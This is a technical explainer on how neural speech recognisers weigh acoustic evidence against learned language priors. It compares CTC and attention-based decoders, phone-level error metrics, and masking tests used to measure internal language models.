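# Acoustic evidence or language priors: testing what neural speech recognisers rely on

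## What does it mean for a speech recogniser to predict from language patterns?

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written symbols, usually words in ordinary spelling and sometimes phonetic symbols. Most current recognisers are neural networks trained on recordings paired with transcripts. They learn what speech sounds like and, as a by-product, what people tend to say. A recogniser can therefore get a sound right either from the recording of that sound or from the sounds and words around it.

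A speaker might say "bnick", with a rather indistinct *n*, and a recogniser might write "brick", which is an English word but not what the speaker said. No English word begins with *bn*. Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026), who built the phonetic transcription benchmark PRiSM, use these two words to illustrate what English speakers know about their own sound system, and they trace the pair to Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle's work of 1968.

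The unit here is the phone, a speech sound as actually pronounced, written in phonetic symbols. A phoneme is a more abstract sound unit that distinguishes one word from another. The word "tell" has one phonemic form, /tɛl/, but a Scot and an American pronounce it with different phones. A word's canonical pronunciation is the one listed in a dictionary, which can differ from the realised pronunciation in a recording.

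Phonotactics is the set of patterns in a language that describe which sounds can follow which, or tend to. These patterns differ between languages and change over time. German words can begin with a *kn* in which the *k* is pronounced, as Old English words could, but modern English words cannot. Phonotactics is also distinct from vocabulary, since "zake" follows the sound patterns of English but is not a word. A recogniser that turned "zake" into "take" would be relying on vocabulary, while one that turned "bnick" into "brick" could be relying on vocabulary, sound patterns or both.

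A model's language prior is the probability it gives each possible output before taking the sound into account, wherever those probabilities come from. The acoustic evidence is the information in the recording about which sounds the speaker produced. People also combine the two. In a classic experiment by Massaro and Cohen, listeners tended to hear a sound halfway between *l* and *r* as *r* after *t* and as *l* after *s*, as English phonotactics would suggest. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) found the same bias in the speech network Wav2Vec2.

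Slips of the tongue are natural examples of speech that departs from the usual patterns of language. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) tested WhisperX, a transcription tool built around OpenAI's Whisper model, on 5,300 slips from podcasts. One speaker, trying to say "about Mitt Romney", put the vowel of "Mitt" into "about". For sound slips like this one, WhisperX wrote the intended word 81% of the time, the form actually spoken 2% of the time, and something else 17% of the time. The 2% figure is uncertain because the script that sorted the outputs was right in about 85% of the cases checked. Some of the correction may also reflect spelling convention, since Whisper learned from ordinary spelling, which has no standard way to write a mispronounced "about".

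The results were different when speakers substituted a whole word, such as "username" for "password". WhisperX wrote the spoken word 31% of the time and the intended one 43%. This would be expected if the recogniser weighs acoustic evidence against a language prior. "Username" sounds nothing like "password", so the acoustic evidence for it is strong, and it is a real word, so the prior against it is mild.

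### Weighing the sound against the expectation

Bayes' rule says how the two sources ought to combine. Write x for the recording and y for a candidate transcription. Zhao and Bell, in *Regarding the Existence of the Internal Language Model in CTC-Based E2E ASR*, set the rule out in its usual form for speech:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The left side is the probability of the transcription given the recording. On the right, p(x|y) is the probability that someone who said y would produce this recording, and it carries the acoustic evidence. The term p(y) is the language prior. The last term, p(x), is the same for every candidate, so for choosing among candidates it drops out:

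p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the second phone can only be *n* or *r*. The sound favours *n* by 3 to 1, but the prior favours *r* by 50 to 1, because many English words begin with *br* and none begin with *bn*. Multiplying the odds gives 50 to 3 in favour of *r*, a probability of 50/53, or about 94%. The recogniser therefore writes "brick", which follows correctly from those two inputs.

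If the sound is removed altogether, only the prior distinguishes the two candidates, and the probability of *r* is 50/51, or about 98%. With the sound restored and a flat prior, which makes *n* and *r* equally likely in advance, the probability of *r* falls to 25% and the recogniser would write "bnick".

The same calculation gives a very different pattern when the speaker does say "brick" and the sound favours *r* by 3 to 1.

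| Word spoken | Probability of *r* from sound and prior | From the prior alone | From the sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bnick" | 94% | 98% | 25% |
| "brick" | 99% | 98% | 75% |

For "brick", every column leads to the same output. For "bnick", the last column parts company with the other two.

A ratio of 3 to 1 is weak evidence, such as a mumbled or noisy recording might give. The sound needs to favour *n* by more than 50 to 1 before the recogniser chooses *n*. At 200 to 1, it would write "bnick" with 80% confidence. A strong prior therefore raises the amount of acoustic evidence needed for an unexpected sound, but enough evidence can still overcome it. Only a prior of exactly zero, which would treat *bn* as impossible, could not be overturned by any recording, because the product would also be zero.

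Speech engineers have long used language patterns to help recognise speech. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), Fry and Denes built the first recogniser that constrained its output with the probabilities of one phoneme following another. They built it at University College London in 1959, and it recognised four vowels and nine consonants. In the dominant systems before neural networks took over the whole task, the language model was a separate component, so engineers could remove it or replace it with a weaker one and see what changed.

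A modern end-to-end network computes p(y|x) directly. Any language prior it learns in training, which researchers call an internal language model, is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns. Zhao and Bell point out that no analytical method separates the two factors for at least one major family of recognisers, those trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Bayes' rule still describes what an ideal recogniser would do, but it can't be used to locate p(y) in the network or measure its strength.

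### Why ordinary accuracy cannot tell the two apart

Measuring how often a recogniser is right on ordinary speech cannot show whether it relies on the sound or on its language prior. People mostly say predictable things, so the two usually agree.

With the invented numbers, a recogniser that ignores the sound scores as well as one that combines the sound and the prior correctly. Three machines must fill the slot after an initial *b*, in speech where the answer is *r* 50 times out of 51. The first uses only the prior, so it always writes *r* and is right 98% of the time. The second uses only the sound, which favours the correct phone by 3 to 1, and is right 75% of the time. The third combines the two correctly, but 3 to 1 evidence never outweighs a 50 to 1 prior, so it also always writes *r* and scores 98%.

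Bharadwaj and colleagues report something close to this with real systems. Their test set was the Speech Accent Archive, in which non-native speakers with 391 different first languages read the same English passage aloud. These recordings should make it easier to detect a recogniser that writes the dictionary form instead of the spoken one. For comparison, they scored a text-based model that converts spelling into canonical pronunciation without using audio. Its phonetic feature error rate (explained below; lower is better) was 10.2. Six of the nine recognisers scored between 8.9 and 10.0, and the other three did worse than the text-based model.

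The comparison is not quite fair, because that model starts from the correct words and a recogniser has to find them. Still, a system with no information about how any of the speakers talked can score near 10 on this test, so such a score is not by itself evidence that a recogniser tracks their accents.

To separate the effects of acoustic evidence and language patterns, a test must break the agreement between them. Researchers can present speech that violates the expected pattern, as "bnick" does, or they can use masking, in which they replace some phones or words with silence and track the recogniser's errors in what remains.

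### When a prior counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails when the test gets harder, as it does in real use. Of the rules that fit a network's training data, only some also work on new data from the same source. Shortcuts are the rules in this smaller group that fail when the data differ systematically from anything in training.

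"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. At least three rules would have worked on the familiar layout (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so no amount of testing on those pictures could have shown which rule the network used. Speech that follows the usual patterns of English poses the same problem for anyone testing a recogniser.

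A recogniser's use of a language prior is not necessarily a shortcut. Under Bayes' rule the prior belongs in the calculation, and when it matches the speech the recogniser encounters, leaving it out produces more errors. A rule that tells stars from moons by their location has no such justification, because being a star has nothing to do with being in the top right corner. A shortcut must also fail under changed conditions, and whether a prior does depends on what changes. An English prior may work well across American speakers but badly on a language with different phonotactics.

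The correct output also depends on what the recogniser is for. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Somebody who stumbles over "brick" while dictating a letter wants "brick" on the page. Alderete and colleagues count an output as accurate if it matches either the spoken form or the intended word, and by that measure WhisperX handled 83% of the slips in sounds correctly. For someone who needs to know what the speaker actually said, it handled 2% correctly.

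Three groups in particular need the second standard:

- Clinicians use phonetic transcripts to document a patient's speech. A faithful record of how a child with a speech sound disorder pronounces words helps to identify the disorder and plan the treatment, and a transcript that repairs the child's errors removes the very thing the clinician is looking for.
- Language teachers, and the software that stands in for them, have to catch the learner's wrong sound in order to correct it.
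- Field linguists want the sounds of a language that may have no standard spelling. A recogniser that carries over the patterns of English or Spanish would record sounds that nobody made.

"Brick" is a wrong answer for all of them. A prior strong enough to produce it is a disadvantage here, though the same prior is useful in other settings, such as noisy dictation.

### How to count the errors

The usual score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate (WER). This is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions found by aligning the output with a reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from telephone speech with 13 reference words, six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 10/13, or 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words add to the error count but not to the number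 of reference words.

Phone error rate (PER) is calculated in the same way as word error rate (WER), but over phones instead of words. It is useful when words are too coarse a unit. *The Faetar Benchmark* (2024), built on recordings of a language with very few resources for speech technology, uses PER because its transcripts record so much variation in pronunciation that WER would be too severe.

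But PER treats every wrong phone as equally wrong. *Universal Automatic Phonetic Transcription into the International Phonetic Alphabet* (2023) objects to this because a *k* with a puff of air and a *k* without one are nearly the same sound, while *k* and *a* have almost nothing in common. Its alternative is the phonetic feature error rate (PFER), which gives a smaller penalty for confusing similar phones.

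The features come from the PanPhon database (Mortensen, Littell and colleagues, *PanPhon*, 2016). It currently describes each phone by 24 features, such as whether the vocal folds vibrate, whether air flows through the nose and whether the lips are rounded. In *HuPER* (2026), a substitution counts as the fraction of the 24 features in which the two phones differ, and an insertion or deletion counts as 1. The score is the lowest total that any alignment gives, divided by the number of phones in the reference.

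The reference for "bnick" has four phones: [b], [n], [ɪ] and [k]. The feature lists in Mortensen (2024), *Articulatory Features*, and PanPhon's *Tools for using the International Phonetic Alphabet with phonological features* show that [n] differs from the English *r*, written [ɹ], in six features. Writing "brick" therefore counts as an error of 6/24, or 0.25, which is 6.25% when divided by the four phones. If the recogniser had written "pnick", only the voicing of the first consonant would have differed.

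| Output for spoken "bnick" | WER | PER | PFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "pnick" | 100% | 25% | 1.04% |
| "bick" | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The last row shows that leaving out the unclear phone adds four times as much to PFER as replacing it with the wrong consonant. A recogniser therefore scores better on PFER by guessing a doubtful phone than by skipping it, and a language prior is a good source of guesses.

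PFER figures from different papers may not be comparable. *POWSM* (2025) divides by the number of phones, as here, and notes that earlier papers reported the average distance over the evaluation set. If "bnick" were the only word in the set, transcribing it as "brick" would give a PFER of 0.25 by the older convention and 0.0625 by the newer one. The scorer in *BranchShine-CR* (2026) counts an insertion or deletion as less than 1 when some of the phone's features are unspecified.

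The choice of reference matters even more. If a recogniser outputs "brick" when the speaker said "bnick", the error is 6.25% measured against the sounds produced, but zero measured against the canonical form of the word the speaker was aiming at. Some clinical work deliberately uses the canonical form. *Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition* (2026), which concerns speech affected by impaired muscle control, scores patients by comparing the recogniser's output with the canonical phones, so a high error rate is supposed to mean impaired speech. If the recogniser corrects what the patient said, the score improves even though the speech hasn't.

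Averages can hide this kind of repair even with a faithful reference. *PEDBench* (2026), a test of whether models detect phonetic errors, observes that PER and PFER are computed over all phones, while the errors of interest are sparse. If a learner mispronounces 2 phones in 100 and a recogniser always writes the canonical form, the recogniser's PER is only 2%, even though it has missed every mispronunciation. *PEDBench* therefore also reports the share of real pronunciation errors that a model accepts as canonical, which is 100% for this recogniser.

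## How do CTC and autoregressive models bring context into a prediction?

When a recogniser outputs "brick" for "bnick", something other than the sound of the *n* has influenced the second phone. That influence can come from the audio of the neighbouring sounds or from the symbols the recogniser has already output. Models trained with CTC can use only the audio, while attention-based encoder-decoders (AEDs), which output one symbol at a time, can use both.

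### CTC: one label for every time step

Recognisers commonly divide audio into frames 10 milliseconds apart, so a recording has many more frames than its transcript has letters. By Jurafsky and Martin's figures, an average word in English conversation lasts about 25 frames and has five letters. Training transcripts do not mark which frames belong to which letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves and colleagues, 2006) introduced a training method that does not need these marks.

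The recording first passes through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a sequence of vectors, one for each time step. A time step often covers several frames, because most encoders shorten the sequence. A final layer converts each vector into a probability for every output symbol, including a special "blank" that stands for no output. Choosing one symbol per time step gives an alignment. To turn an alignment into a transcript, the recogniser merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank:

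b b – n ɪ ɪ – k → b n ɪ k

The blank also keeps genuine double letters apart. An alignment for "dinner" needs a blank between the two *n*'s, or it collapses to "diner".

Many alignments collapse to the same transcript. With three time steps, five of them give "ab": aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. For 50 symbols in 100 steps, with no repeated symbols, Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, puts the number at about 10⁴⁰. CTC adds up the probabilities of them all:

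p(y|x) = Σₐ ∏ₜ pₜ(aₜ|x)

Here a is an alignment that collapses to y, and aₜ is its symbol at time step t. The product is the probability of one alignment, and the sum covers every alignment of y. Training adjusts the network to raise this sum for the correct transcript. The sum can be computed efficiently because an algorithm can merge partial alignments when they reach the same point.

Suppose a recording has two time steps, and at each the network gives *a* a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three alignments collapse to "a" (aa, a– and –a, where – is the blank). Their probabilities are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, so the transcript "a" has a total probability of 0.64. The empty transcript has only one alignment, two blanks, with a probability of 0.36. This is still the most likely single alignment, so a decoder that takes the top symbol at each step outputs the empty transcript, even though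 "a" is more likely. More thorough decoders search over transcripts and add up the probabilities of each one's alignments.

### AED: each symbol depends on the ones before it

An AED also begins with an encoder, but a second network, the decoder, writes the transcript from left to right. At each step the model compares the decoder's current state with every encoder vector, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the vectors using those weights. This is the attention mechanism, and it picks out the part of the recording that matters for the next symbol. From that average and the symbols written so far, the decoder computes a probability for each possible next symbol. It writes one, adds it to the history and repeats the process until it writes a special end symbol. Whisper works this way. There are no blanks and there is nothing to collapse:

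p(y|x) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

For "brick", the product is p(b|x) · p(r|b, x) · p(ɪ|b, r, x) · p(k|b, r, ɪ, x), times the probability of stopping there. The *b* is an explicit input when the decoder chooses between *r* and *n*. The CTC formula conditions only on the recording x. Jurafsky and Martin call the AED decoder "essentially a conditional language model", because it predicts the next symbol from earlier text, as a language model does, but also takes the audio as input.

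### What conditional independence rules out

For a given recording, the symbol a CTC model picks at one time step does not affect the probabilities at any other. This property, called conditional independence, matters when the recording could match either of two whole sequences.

Suppose there are two time steps and the audio is compatible only with "AB" and "CD", equally so. A CTC model that allows for both can only give A and C a probability of ½ each at the first step, and B and D ½ each at the second, so "AB", "AD", "CB" and "CD" all get a probability of ¼. An autoregressive decoder also starts by giving A and C ½ each, but it can then give B a probability of 1 after outputting A, and D a probability of 1 after outputting C.

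| Transcript | CTC | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 25% | 50% |
| CD | 25% | 50% |
| AD | 25% | 0% |
| CB | 25% | 0% |

A mumbled opening to a word might be either "tr" or "sl", both common in English. If the model predicts each sound independently, half the probability goes to "tl" and "sr", which English words do not normally begin with. In Hannun's spelling example, the spoken phrase "triple A" can be correctly transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". Once the recogniser has written an *A*, the next letter should almost certainly be another *A*, but a CTC model cannot use that first *A* to lower the probability of the *r* in "triple".

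### The loophole in the encoder

A CTC model can still learn which sounds go together. Its outputs are independent only given the whole recording, and Zhao and Bell point out that this leaves room for implicit language modelling, since each output can depend on all of the audio. The encoder can carry information about the first sound of a word into the vector for the second. If the ambiguous sound from Massaro and Cohen's experiment follows a clear *t*, the encoder can favour *r* because *r* often followed that kind of audio in training, whether or not the model has output the *t*.

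The encoder can solve part of the "tr" and "sl" problem. Suppose both sounds are unclear, but the rest of the sentence makes "tr" nine times as likely as "sl". The encoder can use that information at both time steps, giving *t* 90% at the first and *r* 90% at the second. "Tr" then gets 81%, "sl" gets 1%, and the two un-English combinations get 9% each. An autoregressive decoder could give those two combinations zero probability, but the CTC model still strongly favours "tr".

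Accounts differ on how much CTC models learn about language. Jurafsky and Martin write that CTC does not implicitly learn a language model. Hannun makes the weaker claim that CTC recognisers learn one much less well than models whose outputs depend on each other. Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, found evidence that CTC models do learn one. They trained a 12-layer encoder with CTC on 960 hours of audiobooks and tested it on TED talks. To adapt a recogniser to new material, engineers can multiply its probabilities by those of an external language model and divide by an estimate of the prior the recogniser learned in training. If a CTC model had learned only that some symbols are more common than others, symbol frequencies would be enough to estimate its prior.

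With the external language model and no correction, the word error rate on the talks was 15.9%. Dividing by symbol frequencies lowered it to between 14.7% and 14.9%, depending on how the frequencies were computed. Dividing by a small language model, trained to imitate the CTC model's own predictions from the preceding symbols, lowered it to 13.8%. This evidence is indirect, because such corrections also help by making a recogniser leave out fewer words. But correcting for frequencies can do that too, and taking the preceding symbols into account still lowered the error rate by about another percentage point. Jurafsky and Martin's statement describes the formula fairly but is too strong for networks with powerful encoders.

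*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) suggests that phone recognisers have the same tendency. Its comparison models, including a CTC model, were trained only on English recordings. A method designed to avoid overfitting to phonotactics generalised better to unseen languages, and the paper infers that the comparison models had overfitted to English sound sequences. This is plausible, but other differences between the methods could also explain the error rates.

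### Where a prior can sit

An encoder can acquire a prior before it processes any transcripts. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two widely used speech networks, first train on untranscribed audio. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this training hides stretches of the input and has the network predict what was there. The network thus learns to infer a sound from its neighbours, which is very close to what a masking test is meant to detect.

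In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) investigated where Whisper's bias towards expected words arises. They synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word replaces a similar-sounding one that fits the context, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper made contextual errors on 153 of them (22%). They then replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity recorded while it processed white noise, and concluded that the bias arises within the encoder, which most people had assumed to handle only acoustics.

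The decoder also contributes. Qwen2-Audio combines the same Whisper encoder with a large language model as its decoder, and it made contextual errors on 251 of the 700 sentences (36%). Because the encoder is the same, the increase must come from the decoder or from how the system uses it.

A decoder given too much text can underuse the audio. In *Non-Autoregressive Transformer ASR with CTC-Enhanced Decoder Input*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave a decoder a CTC model's draft transcript of Mandarin speech to correct. The decoder got 7.2% of characters wrong when it could use the draft characters on both sides of each position, and 6.8% when it could use only the earlier ones. They attribute this to the network's ability to fill a gap from the full text around it without using the speech. In their best version, the decoder reduced the CTC draft's error rate from 6.7% to 6.3%, so the written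 context helped modestly.

Many systems train one encoder on the sum of the AED loss and a weighted CTC loss. Engineers can then switch off the decoder and use only the CTC output, although masking tests on word recognisers suggest that the encoder still contains a language prior.

An external language model is the easiest prior to examine because, as in the older systems, engineers can remove or replace it. Hannun gives the example of a CTC recogniser trained on phone calls between friends, which engineers can adapt to customer support calls by replacing only the language model. Some newer designs pass the encoder's output to a large language model already trained on text. That model writes the transcript, so engineers can't remove it and still have a working recogniser. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers, five of which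 have this design.

### How one wrong symbol affects the next

If a speaker says "AB" and an autoregressive decoder writes C instead of A, that C makes D more likely as the next symbol, so one misrecognised sound can cause two errors. A CTC model that gets the first symbol wrong can still write B, because its next prediction doesn't depend on what it has already written.

The usual training procedure, teacher forcing, makes decoders more vulnerable to this. It gives the decoder the correct transcript as its history, whereas in use the history is the decoder's own output, including any mistakes. *Reducing Exposure Bias in Training Recurrent Neural Network Transducers* (2021) calls the resulting problem exposure bias. One remedy is to put the decoder's own output into the history at some training steps, for example one in ten.

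In *Transducers with Pronunciation-aware Embeddings for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how often errors follow one another in transducers, which are autoregressive recognisers that combine CTC-style alignments with a network that takes the symbols already written as input. On a Mandarin test set, the model got 4.2% of characters wrong after a correct character and 28.7% after a wrong one. The difference does not prove that one error causes the next, because mumbling or background noise would also produce several errors in a row, even in a CTC model.

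Changing the model's input gives better evidence. Mandarin has many characters with the same pronunciation, such as the words for "he" and "she", both *tā*. Xu and colleagues changed the decoder so that its history recorded only part of each earlier character's pronunciation instead of the character itself. Writing "he" for "she" therefore no longer changed the history. The error rate after a wrong character fell from 28.7% to 23.4%, while the rate after a correct one stayed almost the same, at 4.2% before the change and 4.3% after it. The gap between the two rates thus shrank by a little over a fifth when this kind of mistake could no longer affect the history. The remaining gap could come from difficult audio or from mistakes that do change the recorded pronunciation. Runs of errors were short both before and after the change, averaging 1.34 and 1.26 characters respectively.

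Errors can be much worse when the audio gives the decoder too little information. Ginjala and colleagues report that Whisper transcribed an Indian-accented recording of "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers" as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over. Each repetition became part of the decoder's history and made the next one more likely. In their masking tests, such loops accounted for 86% of 51,797 words that Whisper inserted. The recognisers with large language models as decoders inserted 38 times fewer words and almost never looped, unless their encoders compressed the audio heavily. Autoregressive decoding makes loops possible, but how often they happen depends on the rest of the design.

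### Borgholt's comparison of context use

Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2021), in *Do End-to-End Speech Recognition Models Care About Context?*, tested a common belief that AEDs learn a better implicit language model than CTC models. They built both kinds of recogniser around nearly the same encoder, with ten recurrent layers that pass information along the recording in both directions, one time step at a time. They trained one pair on 81 hours of people reading newspaper articles and another on 960 hours of audiobooks. Without an external language model, both had a word error rate of 9.25% on the newspaper test. On the easier audiobook test, the CTC model had 5.13% and the AED 5.45%.

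Their first measure of context was based on gradients. For each character a model wrote, they calculated how much a tiny change to the audio at each moment would alter the model's character probabilities:

r(k,t) = Σ_q Σ_f |∂ŷ(k,q) / ∂x(t,f)|

Here k is the character's position in the transcript and t is a moment in the recording. The sums run over every possible character q and every audio feature f. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring moments until their scores made up a fixed share of the total, such as 10%, and measured the time between the earliest and latest of them. If the selected moments were time steps 3, 7, 8 and 10, the span would be seven steps, or 0.07 seconds. A longer average span means a model is sensitive to more of the surrounding audio.

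The AEDs had longer spans than the CTC models, whichever share the researchers chose. The same was true on TIMIT, a collection of recordings of read sentences with hand-marked word boundaries. To find out why, the researchers changed one component at a time in smaller models. Making the encoder's time steps longer or shorter had no effect, and neither did padding the transcripts with redundant blanks, which makes the decoder take more steps. When they added self-attention, which lets each time step draw directly on all the others, to the CTC model, its spans became as long as the AED's.

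This measure leaves out part of what makes an AED autoregressive. The decoder receives its previous character through a lookup table, which gradients cannot pass through, so the spans miss the effect of that character on the next prediction. Self-attention closed the gap in sensitivity to surrounding audio, but the experiment does not show that it gave the CTC model anything equivalent to a record of the characters already output.

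The other test removed context directly by cropping each TIMIT recording, at its marked word boundaries, to a target word and a set number of words on either side. The researchers counted the word as recognised if it appeared anywhere in the output, so they used only sentences with no repeated words to avoid ambiguity. Both kinds of model did very badly on the word alone and came close to their best performance with about three words on each side. CTC and AED models did not differ consistently, even though the gradients had suggested that the AEDs used more context. Borgholt and colleagues conclude that any extra context the AEDs used did not make them more accurate.

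Cropping shows that context helps, but not necessarily through language patterns. Speakers run their words together, so a word cut out of a sentence is missing neighbouring sounds that shaped its beginning and end. A single-word clip is also very unlike the full sentences these models learned from. And the sentences were ordinary, so sound and context usually agreed.

The self-attention result matters most for current recognisers, because nearly all of their encoders use self-attention. These include the CTC models that Zhao and Bell tested with masking, and every recogniser with a published design in Bharadwaj and colleagues' benchmark. Borgholt's main CTC model had no attention, so it is a poor guide to current recognisers. If the result for the modified model holds at larger scale, a modern CTC encoder is sensitive to about as much of the audio as an AED is, and the main remaining difference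 is whether the model uses the symbols it has already output to predict later ones. However, the result comes from adding one layer to a small model, and a model can also use a wide span of audio for purposes unrelated to phonotactics, such as adjusting to a speaker's voice.

### What masking should do to each architecture

Bharadwaj and colleagues reason that in a masking test, a model relying only on the acoustic evidence for each phone would have the same error rate on the remaining phones however many were silenced. Zhao and Bell expect the error rate to rise somewhat even for a purely acoustic model, because neighbouring sounds affect each other and a longer stretch of speech conveys more about the speaker and the recording. They argue that a strong internal language model makes the rise steeper, because the gaps break up the patterns it learned.

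The differences between the architectures lead to more specific predictions.

| Type of model | Errors on the remaining sounds | Output for the silenced parts |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the sound of each phone | No increase | Nothing |
| CTC with a weak prior in the encoder | Small increase, mostly next to gaps | Mostly nothing |
| CTC with a strong prior in the encoder | Larger increase, reaching further from gaps | Some restored sounds |
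| AED | Larger again, with runs of errors after gaps | Restored sounds, and sometimes repetition |

The amount of restoration should also depend on training. A CTC encoder trained to give consistent output for differently distorted copies of a recording may fill more gaps than an ordinary one.

Masking degrades an AED's output in two ways. Its encoder loses context, as a CTC encoder does, and its decoder has to continue from a history that is missing a word or contains a guess. If the speaker says "the quick brown fox" and silence replaces "quick", the decoder can write "the brown fox", which is a less familiar sequence, or it can insert a guessed adjective and continue from that. Mistakes spread this way only if the decoder relies on its earlier output, so error propagation is a sign of a language prior. But it also makes the masking slope steeper, because one bad guess can cause errors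 in several symbols. An AED could therefore have a much steeper slope than a CTC model without giving its prior much more weight against the sound of any single phone.

The position of errors should help separate these effects. Missing audio can cause errors on both sides of a gap, since most encoders use sound from before and after each point. Errors that spread through the decoder's earlier output can only appear after the gap, because the decoder generates text from left to right.

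## How is a masking test run and scored?

In their masking tests, Zhao and Bell silence words and Bharadwaj and colleagues silence phones, but the steps are nearly the same:

1. Find the start and end time of every word or phone in the test recordings.
2. Pick a masking rate p, such as 0.25, and choose that share of the units at random.
3. Replace the audio of the chosen units with silence, leaving the length of the recording unchanged.
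4. Transcribe the altered recordings.
5. Compute the error rate on the units that are still audible.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at several masking rates, including zero.
7. Plot the error rate against p and fit a straight line, whose gradient is the masking slope.

Bharadwaj and colleagues stop at the plot, while Zhao and Bell fit the line.

Zhao and Bell first used an older type of recogniser to work out when the speaker said each word. Their recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They made one masked copy of the test set for each of seven masking rates between 10% and 40%, so every model was tested on the same gaps. Bharadwaj and colleagues used masking rates of up to 70% on TIMIT, which comes with the times of every phone.

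### Why the curve might be flat

A recogniser that used only each phone's own audio should produce a flat curve if the gaps are random, because the remaining phones are then no easier or harder, on average, than the full set. If the test silenced only rare words, the remaining words would be easier than the full set, and the curve could fall for reasons unrelated to context.

The gaps remove some useful sound even for a purely acoustic model, so Zhao and Bell use the test to compare models. If model A is at least as good as model B at the acoustic part of the task, and A's errors rise faster, they conclude that A has the stronger internal language model. The acoustic condition is hard to check for two unrelated systems, but easy to meet in older recognisers with a separate language model. Zhao and Bell therefore validated the test on one of those first, changing only its language model, and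 found that errors rose fastest with the largest language model.

The masking rate p understates how much context disappears. If we ignore the ends of sentences, the chance that a remaining word has a gap on at least one side is 1 − (1 − p)², which is 19% at p = 0.10 and 64% at p = 0.40. The chance of a gap on both sides is p², which rises from 1% to 16% over the same range. A model that can handle one missing neighbour but not two would have a curve that starts almost flat and then steepens.

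### Sound left over at the edges

Neighbouring phones overlap. In "pin", air usually begins to flow through the nose during the vowel, before the *n*. If a test silences the *n*, the vowel still sounds nasal, so a recogniser that writes *n* may be using acoustic evidence rather than a prior.

*Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking* (2026) silences one consonant at a time to measure how much each contributes to recognising a word. It widens every gap by a margin to reduce traces of the silenced consonant. This would be a drawback in a masking test, because the margin also cuts into the neighbouring sounds, which are what the test scores.

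To deal with the edges of the gaps, Zhao and Bell masked 10% of the training data so that gaps would not be new to the models. They do not say whether the training transcripts still contained the silenced words. If so, the models were trained to restore missing words, and if not, to leave them out.

### An earlier use of masking

*Mask The Bias* (Das, Sunkara and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of masking audio to estimate a CTC model's prior, and it inspired Zhao and Bell's test. Das and colleagues wanted to subtract the prior when a recogniser moves to new material. Engineers can estimate an AED's prior by running the decoder without audio. A CTC model has no separate part that predicts text from text, so Das and colleagues silenced a fifth of the recording at a time and looked at what the model predicted there.

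They divide the recording into five equal stretches and make five copies, each with a different stretch silenced. The model processes the original and all five copies. At each time step, the method compares the symbol probabilities from each copy with those from the original. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it treats the copy's probabilities as showing what the model expects without the sound. It adds up the log probabilities it has kept and rescales them into one distribution, p_prior. The corrected score for a symbol is then:

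score(yₜ) = log p(yₜ|x) − 0.1 log p_prior(yₜ)

The correction lowers the score of symbols that the model would have scored highly anyway. It does not apply at time steps where the model gives the blank a probability of 90% or more, because the blank has no linguistic meaning. Das and colleagues also tried cutting at word boundaries, but cutting into equal stretches worked better.

On LibriSpeech's easier test set, the model's word error rate was 4.0% on its own. Adding an external language model built from the same training transcripts raised it to 4.1%, which Das and colleagues attribute to the same bias being applied twice. Subtracting the estimated prior lowered it to 3.7%. On recordings from the European Parliament, the word error rate was 9.3% with or without the subtraction. The method therefore seems to detect a real prior, at least on some material. But the encoder was trained jointly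 with an attention decoder, so the result does not show that CTC training alone produces such a prior.

Their paper also gives an example of silencing one word at a time. The model correctly transcribed "he is a member of the republican main street partnership". With "the" silenced, it wrote "member of public and main street partnership". With "street" silenced, it wrote "republican mainstream partnership". Both outputs still consist of English words, but each gap also changed the transcription of the word beside it.

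### Two scoring rules

The scorer has to decide how to count the silenced words. If they were counted as ordinary deletions, every recogniser's error rate would rise with the masking rate, even if it correctly wrote nothing in the gaps.

Zhao and Bell treat silenced words as optional. The scorer ignores one substitution or deletion for each of them and divides the remaining errors by the number of audible words. In their example, the speaker says "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with "quick" and the second "the" silenced. The recogniser writes "the brown fox jump over t lazy lazy". The scorer ignores the missing "quick" and the "t", which may be a remnant of "the". That leaves three errors: "jump" for "jumps", an extra "lazy" and a missing "dog". There are seven audible words, so the word error rate is 3/7, or 43%. Ordinary scoring would give 5/9, or 56%.

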